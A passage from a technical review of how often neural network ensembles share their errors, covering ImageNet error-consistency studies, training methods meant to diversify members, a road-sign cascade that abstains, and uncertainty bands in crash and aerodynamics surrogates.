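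Meding and colleagues then repeated the count with eleven models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network, a network trained to resist deliberate alterations, one that could see only small patches of the image, and CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures with their captions. At least ten of the eleven models were right on 46.0% of images, and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%. An alarm that compared all the labels would go off if even one model differed, so the 11.5% overstates how often the models would be wrong without triggering it. The paper's text does not give the figure for all eleven.

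### What remains after removing the extreme images

Meding and colleagues tested whether the overlap comes from the test images, rather than from networks of different designs learning to work in the same way because they were trained on the same pictures. Without retraining the networks, they removed the images that all of them got right or all got wrong and measured $\kappa$ again on the rest. It fell sharply, and for many pairs it was close to zero.

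The difficulty function $\theta$ in Eckhardt and Lee's model explains this. Errors that are independent on each image are still correlated across a test set of uneven difficulty. Suppose that 48.2% of images have $\theta$ = 0, 14.3% have $\theta$ = 1, and the remaining 37.5% are all equally difficult. This middle group must have a $\theta$ of about 0.44 to match the average error rate of 31%. The correlation is then 0.57 over all images, although it is exactly zero within the middle group. The observed correlation of 0.7 is higher, so difficulty must also vary within the middle group.

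Meding and colleagues tried other shapes for the distribution of difficulty, including one in which the number of images falls steadily as difficulty rises. Only a distribution with a peak at each end reproduced their counts.

The test has a possible flaw, because it uses the networks' own answers to choose which images to remove. With only two networks, deleting every image on which both were right or both were wrong would leave only disagreements, so $\kappa$ would be negative however similar the networks were. But if thirteen networks err independently on equally difficult images, deleting the unanimous ones cannot push their average correlation below −1/12, or about −0.08. This effect is much too small to explain a fall from 0.7.

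For an ensemble alarm, the extreme images matter far more than the middle ones. With $\theta$ = 0.44, five members are all wrong on 1.7% of the middle group, or about 0.65% of all images. They are also all wrong on every image at the hard end, which makes up 14.3% of all images. So about 96% of the errors all five members share come from images on which a hundred more networks would also have failed.

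Even a single network is inconsistent on middle images. From one pass through the training data to the next, Meding and colleagues' standard network switched between right and wrong on an average of 12.4% of test images, while its accuracy often hardly changed. When two separately trained networks have a $\kappa$ of 0.7, one is right and the other wrong on about 13% of images. The two figures are not quite comparable because the first includes early passes, when a network is still changing quickly.

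### Training data, architecture and initialiser

Gottschalk and colleagues tested which differences between two networks reduce the correlation between their errors. They trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10. The two networks in a pair either trained on the same images or on separate halves, had the same architecture or differed by one extra layer in the second network, and used the same formula or different formulas for drawing random starting weights. Each of the eight combinations had ten pairs.

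With the same training images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for CIFAR-10. With separate training images, it was 0.57 to 0.58 for letters and 0.65 to 0.66 for CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture or initialiser made almost no difference in either case, but both changes were mild. The architectures differed by only one convolutional layer, which is much less than the difference between a convolutional network and a transformer. Both initialisers drew random starting weights, one from a bell curve and the other from a uniform range.

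It is tempting to conclude that separate training data make a better pair of channels. But the networks with separate data were also less accurate:

| | Letters, same data | Letters, separate data | CIFAR-10, same data | CIFAR-10, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 8.8% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 33.9% |
| Error correlation | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Both wrong | 6.5% | 6.5% | 22.3% | 26.3% |

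The last row is calculated from the first two with the formula for correlated errors. Training the networks on separate data did not change the rate of shared errors for letters and raised it for CIFAR-10. The correlation fell because each network made additional errors of its own. A second network trained on separate data repeated a smaller share of the first one's errors, 62% instead of 74% for letters, but the first network also made more errors.

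The difference in accuracy is odd. According to the paper, every network trained on only half of the data, to make the comparison fair. If so, a network's accuracy could not depend on which images its partner saw, yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by six percentage points, many times the variation between runs. Perhaps the networks with separate data had fewer training images, in which case part of the fall in correlation would come from having less data rather than different data.

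Meding and colleagues' result also supports this, since their $\kappa$ stayed near 0.7 even for networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet. Each half held more than 600,000 images, while a half of Gottschalk and colleagues' training sets held 30,000 letters or fewer than 19,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. With as many examples as ImageNet has, a network probably learns much the same things from either random half.

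### Errors made with confidence

Knowing that some images are harder than others would be useful at run time if the networks' own uncertainty revealed which ones. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this. They added up the entropies of the two networks' outputs for each image, sorted the images by the total, and cut them into eight equal groups. Within a group of equally difficult images, errors should be independent. These are the correlations for pairs with the same architecture and initialiser, starting from the most confident group:

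| Group | Letters, same data | Letters, separate data | CIFAR-10, same data | CIFAR-10, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 8 (least confident) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

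The errors were correlated in every group, so entropy is a poor stand-in for difficulty. Meding and colleagues found nearly independent errors only after using the true labels to remove the extreme images, which a system in operation cannot do.

The top of the table looks alarming because it suggests that when two networks are confident, the second repeats every error of the first. To test that reading, we need to check how many errors there are, whether they are really errors, and how the images got into the group.

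The correlation between two networks' errors can be near 1 even when they make very few. If both networks choose the same label for every image in a group, they are always right or wrong together, and the correlation is 1 whether they make one error or a thousand. Each group of letters holds 8,200 images, so if 0.1% of the answers in the most confident group were wrong, that group would contain about 8 of the roughly 5,800 errors a network makes on the whole test set. The correlations show how the errors overlap, but a hazard analysis also needs the number of errors, which the table does not give.

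Some of those few may be mistakes in the labels rather than in the networks' answers. When a clearly written A is labeled B, every good network will confidently answer A, and the test will count a shared confident error. Ordinary mistakes are rare among confident answers, so wrong labels can make up a large part of the confident errors counted.

Sorting by the two networks' combined entropy also favours cases where they agree. Suppose network 1 makes 100 confident errors (an invented number), and network 2 confidently gives the same wrong label on 40 of them and is unsure on the other 60. Only the 40 end up in the most confident groups, where the correlation is 1. The 60 fall into later groups, although they are the cases where a second network is useful. For a system in which network 1 acts and network 2 checks, it would be better to sort by network 1's confidence alone and count how many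 of its confident errors network 2 repeats.

The table shows that both networks are confident on some errors, and that comparing labels catches almost none of these. It does not show whether they are a large or a tiny part of the total.

### Wrong agreement and wrong disagreement

Correlation and error consistency record only whether networks are wrong, not whether they choose the same wrong label. The two counts by Hepburn and colleagues make that distinction. Average wrong agreement is the share *s* of identical wrong labels, averaged over all pairs of members:

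$$\overline{WA} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)N}\sum_{i<j}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\,[\,f_i(x_n)=f_j(x_n)\neq y_n\,]$$

Here *N* is the number of test inputs and $y_n$ is the true label. Average wrong disagreement averages the share *w* of differing wrong labels in the same way.

Hepburn and colleagues used these measures to compare two ways of obtaining members. The usual way is to train each member from its own random seed. The other is to train two copies of a network from the same starting weights, on separate halves of CIFAR-10, with settings that keep the two solutions close together. Often any weighted average of the two sets of weights then also works as a network. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity, and it provides any number of members after training only two networks.

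The last column in the table below estimates detection coverage. The paper reports the error rate of each ensemble but not of its members. An average member is usually no better than the ensemble, so dividing the wrong agreement by the ensemble's error rate gives an upper limit on the share of errors that comparing two members would miss.

| Members | Wrong agreement | Wrong disagreement | Coverage of a pair, at least |
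|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, separate seeds | 10.5% | 8.1% | 52% |
| ResNet, connected | 19.7% | 4.5% | 29% |
| VGG, separate seeds | 11.2% | 7.6% | 49% |
| VGG, connected | 19.6% | 4.3% | 28% |
| Multilayer perceptron, separate seeds | 18.5% | 20.6% | 60% |
| Multilayer perceptron, connected | 24.5% | 16.5% | 48% |

ResNet and VGG are convolutional networks, while a multilayer perceptron treats the pixels as a list of numbers. Connected members of the convolutional ensembles repeated each other's wrong labels almost twice as often as separately trained members did. The perceptrons were by far the least accurate, but a larger share of their errors was scattered, so comparing members would catch more of them. This doesn't make perceptrons preferable, because their ensemble was still wrong on 46% of images.

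Both measures work on pairs and ignore confidence, so neither counts the common-mode confident errors that an alarm misses. With a threshold *t* on the averaged confidence, that count is no harder to make:

$$\text{missed}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\,[\,f_1(x_n)=\dots=f_M(x_n)\neq y_n \text{ and } \max_k \bar p(k|x_n) > t\,]$$

Dividing this by the ensemble's error rate gives the share of errors that neither the comparison nor the confidence check catches.

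Wrong answers that many models share also seem harder to detect by other methods. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) took images that a model got wrong, altered them slightly, and checked whether the model gave the same wrong answer. In one test domain, the model repeated its wrong answer 61% of the time if at least three-quarters of the models from other families had also given it, and 27% of the time if at most a quarter had. In another domain, the figures were 19% and 6%. Asking a model again with a slightly altered image, a plausible backup for an ensemble, would therefore have worked worst here on the errors that an ensemble misses. The comparison does not control for each model's confidence, so the shared answers may have been the confident ones.

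### Where shared errors come from

Some errors that networks appear to share are caused by wrong labels in the test set. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. Even if all of those images were among the 14.3% that their thirteen networks all got wrong, more than half of that group would need another explanation. They conclude that label errors have only a minor influence on the pattern. But the 4.7% of images that all 66 models in the earlier survey got wrong is smaller than the estimated share of wrong labels, so label errors could account for all of it. As models improve, wrong labels may account for a growing share of the errors that all of them appear to make.

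Some researchers now use agreement between models to look for wrong labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) took the images to which GPT-5.4 and the image model SigLIP2 gave the same label, and chose those two models because their errors were uncorrelated. In benchmarks derived from ImageNet, the estimated error rate on such images was 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as in ImageNet, which the paper attributes to labelling errors that the derived benchmarks inherited and amplified. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) makes a related claim in its title, that selecting images on which models fail raises the proportion of label errors in a benchmark. Some errors that all networks share may therefore be wrong labels, so a person has to check them before they are counted against an ensemble.

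Labelling mistakes can also hide shared errors. If the same people label the training and test images and consistently give one kind of sign the same wrong label, every network will learn that label and the test will count it as correct. Comparing the networks with each other or with the test labels would not reveal the error.

Ambiguity is the best documented of the remaining causes. Meding and colleagues asked eight people whether each of 300 images had one clear main subject. The networks' mean accuracy was 64% on images that did, 44% on images where people were unsure, and 37% on images that did not. An ImageNet label names a single object, so every network can give the wrong label for a photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mug and a screen without misjudging what it shows.

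The researchers also built a dataset out of pure noise, in which the classes differed only in how strongly the pixels varied. Its labels are correct by construction, but neighbouring classes overlap, so some samples look more typical of the next class than of their own. Different networks trained on it made errors about as consistent with one another as on ImageNet. Even an ideal classifier would get such samples wrong, and no ensemble can be more accurate than that classifier.

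*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 images of skin lesions that every model misclassified. If all the images had been equally difficult, there would have been between 0 and 3. The paper's title attributes the errors to ambiguity in the images, but its analysis also lists biases from training and the models' shared data and architectures as possible causes. The count alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

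If an image is ambiguous, people should struggle with it too, so their errors offer one way to check for ambiguity. Nine people saw pairs of ImageNet photographs, one that all networks got right and one that all got wrong. They picked out the harder one 81% of the time. Among ordinary photographs, then, those that are difficult for people partly overlap with those that are difficult for networks.

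The cue-conflict images gave the opposite result. Geirhos and colleagues found a $\kappa$ of only 0.07 between ResNet-50 and people, compared with 0.33 among people, while the networks shared many errors with one another. The likely cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, so they tend to classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Texture usually matches the object in photographs, and networks of every architecture had learned to use it. The digit-and-photograph test that Yunis describes shows the same effect more cleanly, because the experimenters built the shortcut themselves.

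Texture shortcuts seem to explain less of what happens on ordinary photographs. One of Meding and colleagues' eleven models was trained on pictures with altered textures, which discourages that shortcut, and the group still showed the usual pattern.

A person who checks an ensemble's answers will probably make different mistakes from its members, though their mistakes may overlap more than the figure of 0.07 suggests. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark of distorted images, found $\kappa$ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and recent vision models.

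Evidence that gaps in the training data cause shared errors is more indirect. Meding and colleagues' networks had a mean accuracy of 61% on images that showed their subject normally, and 34% when its position or the viewpoint was very odd. Odd views are presumably rare in the training data, but they may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. A better test would use networks trained on images from different sources. Training two networks on separate halves of one collection does not test the idea, because any kind of image the collection lacks is missing from both halves. CLIP and another of the eleven models had learned from other, much larger collections, but the count allowed one exception, so it may have hidden the images that one of those two got right.

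The last of the known causes is deliberate alteration of the input. Since at least 2013, researchers have found that an input changed slightly to fool one network often fools others too, including networks of a different design. Meding and colleagues connect this to the similar boundaries between classes that networks learn. Such an input is a common cause of failure, and test data cannot show how often it will occur, because that depends on whether someone wants the system to fail.

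## Experiments that try to make networks fail on different inputs

Removing the correlation between two networks' errors is easy if one of them is allowed to be useless. Suppose one network reads handwritten letters with an error rate of 9%, and its partner guesses one of the 26 letters at random. Their errors are uncorrelated, and comparing their labels catches 96% of the first network's errors, because a random guess rarely matches the wrong letter. However, the comparison also flags 96% of all images.

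A method that makes networks differ must therefore reduce the errors the alarm misses without interrupting too many right answers. Splitting the training data at random between two networks did not reduce those errors, since the networks were still wrong together at least as often.

### Penalising shared mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained two small networks together on letters and added a term to the loss:

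$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\Big([f_1(x_n)\neq y_n]\ln\big(1-p_2(f_1(x_n)|x_n)\big) + [f_2(x_n)\neq y_n]\ln\big(1-p_1(f_2(x_n)|x_n)\big)\Big)$$

Whenever one network misclassifies a training image, *J* grows with the probability that the other network gives to the same wrong label. If network 1 classifies a Q as an O and network 2 gives O a probability of 0.9, the image adds 2.3 to the sum. If network 2 gives O only 0.1, it adds 0.1. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much *J* counts relative to the ordinary loss.

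Network 2 can lower this term by moving its probability to the right letter or to a different wrong one. Either change would set off an alarm that compares the networks' labels. The researchers measured the correlation between errors, which reflects only the first change, so their figures may understate the benefit for detection.

At $\lambda$ = 200, the correlation fell from about 0.7 to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from just over 91% to about 72%. If the two networks are equally accurate, the formula for correlated errors implies that both are wrong on 6.6% of images without the penalty and on 13% or 14% with it. With the penalty, the second network is wrong on about half of the images the first gets wrong, down from three-quarters, but the first makes three times as many errors.

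A mild penalty did better. At $\lambda$ = 7.5, the correlation was about 0.5 and the individual networks lost only a little accuracy. The accuracy of their summed outputs rose by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. At that correlation, the networks are wrong together less often than before as long as each is wrong on fewer than about 12% of images.

The researchers then trained five networks with the same penalty on every pair. The last column gives the share of images on which at least one network was right and at least one was wrong. An alarm that compares all the labels must go off on these images.

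| Training | Mean error correlation | Accuracy of members | All five wrong | All five right | Labels must differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.67 | 91% | 4% | 85% | 11% |
| Together, $\lambda$ = 1 | 0.65 | 91% | 4% | 84% | 12% |
| Together, $\lambda$ = 10 | 0.53 | 85% to 91% | 3% | 76% | 21% |
| Together, $\lambda$ = 100 | 0.43 | 39% to 91% | 7% | 30% | 63% |

At $\lambda$ = 10, the penalty reduced the errors that all five networks shared from 4% to 3%, perhaps a quarter, and nearly doubled the alarms. The published figures are whole percentages, so the true reduction could be smaller. At $\lambda$ = 100, one network kept its accuracy while the others deteriorated, which is the useless-partner solution again. Gottschalk and colleagues also penalised the correlation directly, which produced negative correlations but improved the ensemble even less.

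The mild penalty changed confident errors much less for letters than for photographs. When the researchers again sorted test images by the two networks' combined entropy, the correlation in the three most confident groups of letters stayed at 0.99 or above. In the same groups for CIFAR-10, it fell from 1.0, 0.99 and 0.94 to 0.89, 0.76 and 0.63. So a penalty can affect some confident errors, but not those that come from consistently wrong training labels, because *J* counts a reproduced wrong label as correct.

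### Rewarding disagreement in large networks

A more common approach rewards members for disagreeing on every training image, whether or not anyone is wrong. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles, using four versions of the reward. Each amounts to minimising

$$\text{average loss of the members} - w\,D$$

where *D* is a measure of disagreement, such as the variance or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and *w* sets the size of the reward.

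The effect of rewarding disagreement depended on network size. The reward improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles. Among 134 large-network ensembles, it made 61% worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% with a moderate reward and 70.2% with a strong one. Penalising disagreement left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

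This happens because large networks already classify most images correctly and with confidence. If four members each give the right label a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's loss is 0.01. Disagreement can increase only if some member becomes less sure, and if one drops to 0.6, the loss rises to 0.11. On an image where all four give the right label a probability of only 0.01, moving one member to 0.6 lowers the loss from 4.6 to 1.8. That decrease is about 27 times the increase on the first image, so pushing members apart on every image lowers the average loss only if shared confident errors make up more than about 4% of images. This estimate also assumes that the push moves a member toward the right label instead of another wrong one.

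To see which images the extra disagreement fell on, Abe and colleagues took the test images on which the rewarded ensembles disagreed most and checked how an ordinary ensemble had done on them. The ordinary ensemble had been right on most of them, and that share grew as the reward got stronger. They point out that a reward that affected only the errors would amount to a perfect error detector.

For an alarm, this means the reward mostly adds false alarms. However, the study measured accuracy and loss, not detection coverage. An engineer might accept losing 0.4 percentage points of ImageNet accuracy in return for many fewer shared errors, but the published results don't show whether the reward achieves this.

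Gottschalk and colleagues' penalty avoids part of the problem because it applies only when a network gets a training image wrong. That may also limit it to small networks, because a large network can fit nearly all its training images, leaving hardly anything to penalise.

Networks that predict a quantity are an exception, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that large ensembles of these networks can benefit from training that rewards disagreement among members.

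They also tested diversity that doesn't worsen the members' individual performance. From 31 CIFAR-10 and 92 ImageNet architectures, they assembled 1,477 mixed ensembles of four networks with similar performance. These slightly outperformed single-architecture ensembles with equally good members. But the best ensembles contained the strongest networks, whose predictions differed least. This was also true on shifted images.

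Stronger members can also be safer, even though they disagree less. Suppose two weak networks err on 10% of images and comparing them catches 60% of the errors, so 4% of images pass with an undetected error. Two stronger networks err on 5%, and comparing them catches only half of the errors, but only 2.5% of images pass with an undetected error. These figures are invented, but Mania and colleagues' surveys suggest that accurate networks share about the same fraction of their errors as less accurate ones. In a failure mode and effects analysis, the stronger networks would get a better rating for how often errors occur, but the same or a worse rating for detection.

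### Repulsion between members

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, made members repel one another during training. Each update combines the usual step toward fitting the data with a push away from similar members. The similarity of members *i* and *j* is

$$k(f_i,f_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2}{h}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical members and fades to zero with distance, at a rate set by *h*. The distance can be between the members' weights or, in function space, between their predictions on a batch of training images. The motive is Bayesian: with infinitely many members, the repelled ensemble would converge to the posterior distribution.

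D'Angelo and Fortuin trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the ensembles recognised house numbers as unfamiliar. In the last two columns, 50% is what guessing would score.

| Ensemble | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Detection by disagreement | Detection by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 73.6% | 84.3% |
| Repulsion between weights | 85.9% | 73.5% | 83.8% |
| Repulsion between predictions | 84.9% | 75.8% | 79.1% |

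Pushing the networks' weights apart had almost no effect on disagreement, as expected if networks with distant weights can make similar predictions. Pushing their predictions apart made disagreement a better detector of unfamiliar images, but it worsened entropy, which had been the best detector, by a larger amount. On an easier task, with clothing as the familiar images and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar ones, pushing predictions apart improved both detectors without reducing accuracy.

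Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, attribute such mixed results to the images on which members are pushed to differ. Repulsion on the training images makes members disagree where the data already determine the answer. The researchers propose using unlabelled images from elsewhere, or training images whose patches have been shuffled. To save computation, they kept one trained network fixed and used ten separate final layers as the members.

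The table shows their results for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The detection columns use the same scale as before, with entropy for the single network and disagreement for the rest.

| Method | Accuracy | Scenes | Textures | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80.8% | 79.4% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| Ten final layers, no repulsion | 80.6% | 78.8% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Repulsion on the training images | 80.6% | 57.7% | 51.5% | 45.8% |
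| Repulsion on unlabelled photographs | 80.5% | 82.4% | 90.4% | 94.3% |
| Five separate networks | 83.3% | 77.7% | 83.9% | 82.3% |

Applying repulsion to the training images made disagreement nearly useless as a detector, and on house numbers it did worse than guessing. With repulsion on other photographs instead, disagreement was a better detector than that of five full networks and took a small fraction of the compute.

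The drawback is that all ten members use the same features. If the fixed network represents a Q as though it were an O, every final layer receives the same misleading input. The members can learn to disagree about unfamiliar images and still make the same mistake on a familiar one, and these tests cover only unfamiliar images. Steger and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not help if the chosen images do not cover what the system will encounter in use.

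Repulsive ensembles have since spread to other fields. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes one for sorting real objects from artefacts in telescope images.

### When members split over a shortcut

Ordinary training alone sometimes makes members disagree strongly. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) grouped the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and added a shortcut to 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. In one version they coloured the whole image red, green or blue according to its class, and in the other they added a single coloured pixel in a corner. They trained ensembles of three small networks in the standard way and tested them on uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from the training data.

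When 95% or 100% of the training images had the colour shortcut, the members typically gave different classes, each with near-full confidence. Without a shortcut, their doubt and disagreement varied, and few zeros split them completely. The single pixel had a weaker effect. When every training image had it, the members disagreed at first and then agreed more as training went on.

The split probably arises for the reason behind Young's second theorem. If colour alone determines the class, training doesn't fix how a network classifies an uncoloured digit, so its answer depends on its random start. Whether the members disagree, and so give a warning, is therefore partly luck. If each member independently chose one of the three classes with equal probability for all uncoloured digits, three members would all choose the same class in 1 of 9 ensembles, and five members in 1 of 81. Such an ensemble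 would be confident and unanimous on every uncoloured image.

The members also split only when the shortcut is missing from the input. If a red 8 appeared, every member that had learned to use colour would put it in the class for 1 to 3, and the ensemble would not flag the error, as in the digit-and-photograph test that Yunis describes. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that members may all adopt the same shortcut without conflict.

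The strong disagreement came with poor accuracy. On uncoloured digits from 1 to 9, the ensemble was right 97% of the time after training without a shortcut, 67% when 95% of the training images had colour, and 41% when all of them did. Most alarms on the last ensemble would have been justified, because it was wrong more often than right. The disagreement was useful for detecting a badly trained ensemble before deployment, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a competent ensemble would raise.

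Some researchers train ensemble members to disagree to find features other than the shortcut. Wimmer and colleagues cite methods that add penalties or show the members out-of-distribution images during training. Using out-of-distribution images relies on the same idea as Steger and colleagues' repulsion.

### Different views of the same object

Another option is to give each member a different input without changing the training. Gottschalk and colleagues tried this with three-dimensional models of handwritten digits. They rotated each digit to five fixed angles, flattened each view into a picture, and trained each of five networks on one angle only.

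The mean error correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for networks that had all seen the same letters. The networks were also much less accurate, scoring between 70% and 82%.

| Five separately trained networks | Average error | All five wrong | All five right | Accuracy of summed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, same image for all | 9% | 4% | 85% | 92% |
| Digits, a different view for each | 25% | 3% | 39% | 89% |

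With different views, an alarm that compares all five labels would miss at most 12% of the average network's errors, compared with about 45% for letters. But the networks all gave the correct label on only 39% of the digits, and their labels differed on at least 58%, so the system would stop on most digits.

A looser rule that accepts any label with three votes would use the views better. At least three of the five networks were right on 82% of the digits, so this rule would answer at least that many correctly. On some of the remaining 18%, three or more networks would agree on a wrong label, but the published figures do not separate these cases from those where no label gets three votes.

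Adding the penalty on shared mistakes brought no further gain. The strongest penalty lowered the correlation to 0.15, but the share of digits that at least one network got right fell from 97% to 88%.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from using different views and how much from having more information in total. A single network that received all five pictures might have been more accurate than the ensemble, but there would have been no separate predictions to compare. Gottschalk and colleagues draw the same distinction for cars. If one network fuses the camera, lidar and radar data, the car has several sensors but only one perception channel, and redundancy helps only if some of the data is processed separately.

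Real sensors could differ more from one another than five views of one digit do. Fog blocks a camera's view but affects radar much less, the kind of negative covariance Littlewood thought rare. But the same confusing object may mislead several sensors. Gottschalk and colleagues leave open how their result carries over to real perception tasks, and they calculate that correlations as low as those they found would cut the test data needed for a safety claim by at most a factor of ten.

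### A cascade that can refuse to answer

*Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, by Aldomà, Brando and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describes an ensemble for safety-related systems in which at most one member classifies each image, so the members don't check one another. A network called a meta-classifier first estimates whether the first model will classify the image correctly. If the estimate exceeds 0.9, the first model answers. Otherwise, the image goes to a second meta-classifier, paired with a model trained on the images that the first stage rejected. If the second meta-classifier also rejects the image, the image goes to a third pair. If all three meta-classifiers reject it, the system hands it to an outside decision maker or triggers a safety measure, such as slowing the car.

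The group tested three stages on 12,630 German road signs in 43 classes:

| System | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| First model with its meta-classifier | 52.7% | 5.5% | 41.7% |
| All three stages | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

The first meta-classifier provided most of the protection. It rejected 4,038 of the first model's 4,738 errors, a detection coverage of 85%, but also 16% of the model's correct answers. The later models mainly made the system answer more often. They added 1,436 correct answers and 303 wrong ones, an error rate of 17%, compared with about 10% for the first model's accepted answers.

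The counts also contain a small example of negatively correlated errors. Among the images the first stage rejected, the second model was right on 35% of those the first model got wrong and on 29% of those it got right. Training a model on its predecessor's difficult images therefore shifted its errors slightly toward other images, though it was still wrong on most of the rejected images.

The models in this test misclassified more than a third of the images, while the best networks in a 2011 competition exceeded 99% accuracy on the same signs. Such weak models make many mistakes that are easy to predict, and the rare errors of a good model may be much harder for a meta-classifier to spot. A meta-classifier trained on the same mislabelled images would also accept the same wrong answers.

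### Which changes were worth their cost

Giving members different inputs reduced the share of errors in common more than any other change. It is worthwhile when each input supports a good network by itself, which was not the case in the toy experiment. A mild penalty on shared mistakes requires fewer resources, but the evidence for it comes from small networks, and with five members it reduced the share modestly while almost doubling the number of alarms. Repulsion on the training images and general rewards for disagreement are poor choices for large classifiers because they disturb answers that were already right.

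Repulsion on unlabelled images improved the recognition of unfamiliar inputs, and the Barcelona meta-classifiers caught errors without comparing the members. Neither experiment shows that members stopped sharing their errors. In these results, the most dependable way for a builder with only one kind of input to reduce undetected errors is to train more accurate members, even though they will disagree less.

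## Application studies in engineering, medical imaging and driving

Most of the experiments so far used small images with one label each. Engineers and doctors need an ensemble to flag a wrong crash forecast, a wrongly outlined tumour or a missed pedestrian, and several recent studies tested how well ensembles do this.

### Ten networks that agreed on the wrong curve

Simulating a full car crash can take thousands of processor hours, so carmakers train networks to approximate the simulator. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, tested an ensemble on a simpler problem, a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. The simulations differed only in the thickness of the beam's two steel parts. Given those thicknesses, a network predicted how 13,882 points on the beam would move over 101 time steps.

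Chavare trained ten networks with different seeds on the same 85 simulations and tested them on five others. The test used the displacement of one point on the front of the beam, about 180 mm, which is the kind of figure a crash engineer would watch. At each time step, Chavare drew a band two standard deviations either side of the ensemble's mean. If the spread matched the error, the true curve would lie inside the band at about 95% of time steps.

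| Held-out run | Thickness of first part | Average error of the ten networks | Average width of band | Time steps with the true value inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.70 mm | 2.4% | 2.4 mm | 5% |
| 37 | 2.00 mm | 2.5% | 3.7 mm | 6% |
| 83 | 2.62 mm | 3.6% | 10.0 mm | 65% |
| 5 | 2.79 mm | 3.0% | 11.1 mm | 67% |
| 33 | 2.77 mm | 3.1% | 11.1 mm | 67% |

In runs 16 and 37, the networks agreed closely and were all wrong in the same direction, a shared bias that no measure of spread can detect.

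Chavare traces the wider bands in the other three runs to one badly trained network. Nine of the ten networks had test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, but the tenth stopped improving early and had an error of 6.69%. Chavare kept it because an occasional bad training run is part of the method.

One outlying network can produce a wide band on its own. Suppose nine members predict the same value and the tenth is off by *d* millimetres. The mean shifts by 0.1*d* and the standard deviation is 0.3*d*, so a band of two standard deviations either side of the mean reaches 0.7*d* beyond the nine on one side and 0.5*d* on the other. One network about 9 mm off is therefore enough to make the band 11 mm wide. Because the band widens on both sides, it can contain the true curve even when the outlying network is further from the truth than the other nine.

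Half of the possible five-member ensembles of these ten networks would include the bad one. The other half would presumably have had narrow bands in every run.

The three runs with wide bands also used steel thicker than the 1.4 to 2.6 mm range the paper gives for its simulations, so a warning there was appropriate. Sending every run with a band wider than 5 mm back to the simulator would have checked the three runs with the largest errors. But the band would have been misleading as a margin of error in all five runs, most of all in the two where it was narrowest.

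Chavare compared the ensemble with a single network that switched off some of its neurons at random, both in training and in use, and took the spread of 50 of its predictions as an uncertainty band. This band contained the true value at every time step of all five runs, probably mostly because it was wide everywhere (12.6 to 15.3 mm in every run). The network's average error was 4.5%, compared with 2.9% for the ensemble.

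### Where the spread followed the error

Tangsali and colleagues had better results with five networks that predict air pressure and friction on the surface of a car. They trained the networks only on fastbacks, which have a sloping rear, and tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estate cars.

At first the networks' 95% intervals contained the true value at only 68% of points on the fastbacks. The researchers then multiplied the spread by constants between 2.6 and 3.4, which they fitted on another 100 fastbacks. With the same constants, the intervals contained 95.4% of the true values on fastbacks and 94.7% on both other body styles.

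A constant correction works only if the ratio of error to spread is about the same from case to case. The ratio was roughly constant in this study, at least on average over many points, but it varied too much for the bumper beam. A multiplier large enough to correct the band for run 16 would have made the beam's other bands uselessly wide.

The spread was also higher on estate cars. A randomly chosen estate had a higher average spread than a randomly chosen fastback 88% of the time. For notchbacks the figure was 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but the networks' pressure error was only 4% higher on notchbacks than on fastbacks, so there was little need for a warning. On estates the error rose by 35% and the spread by only 11%, so the spread indicated that the shape was unfamiliar but understated how much worse the predictions had become.

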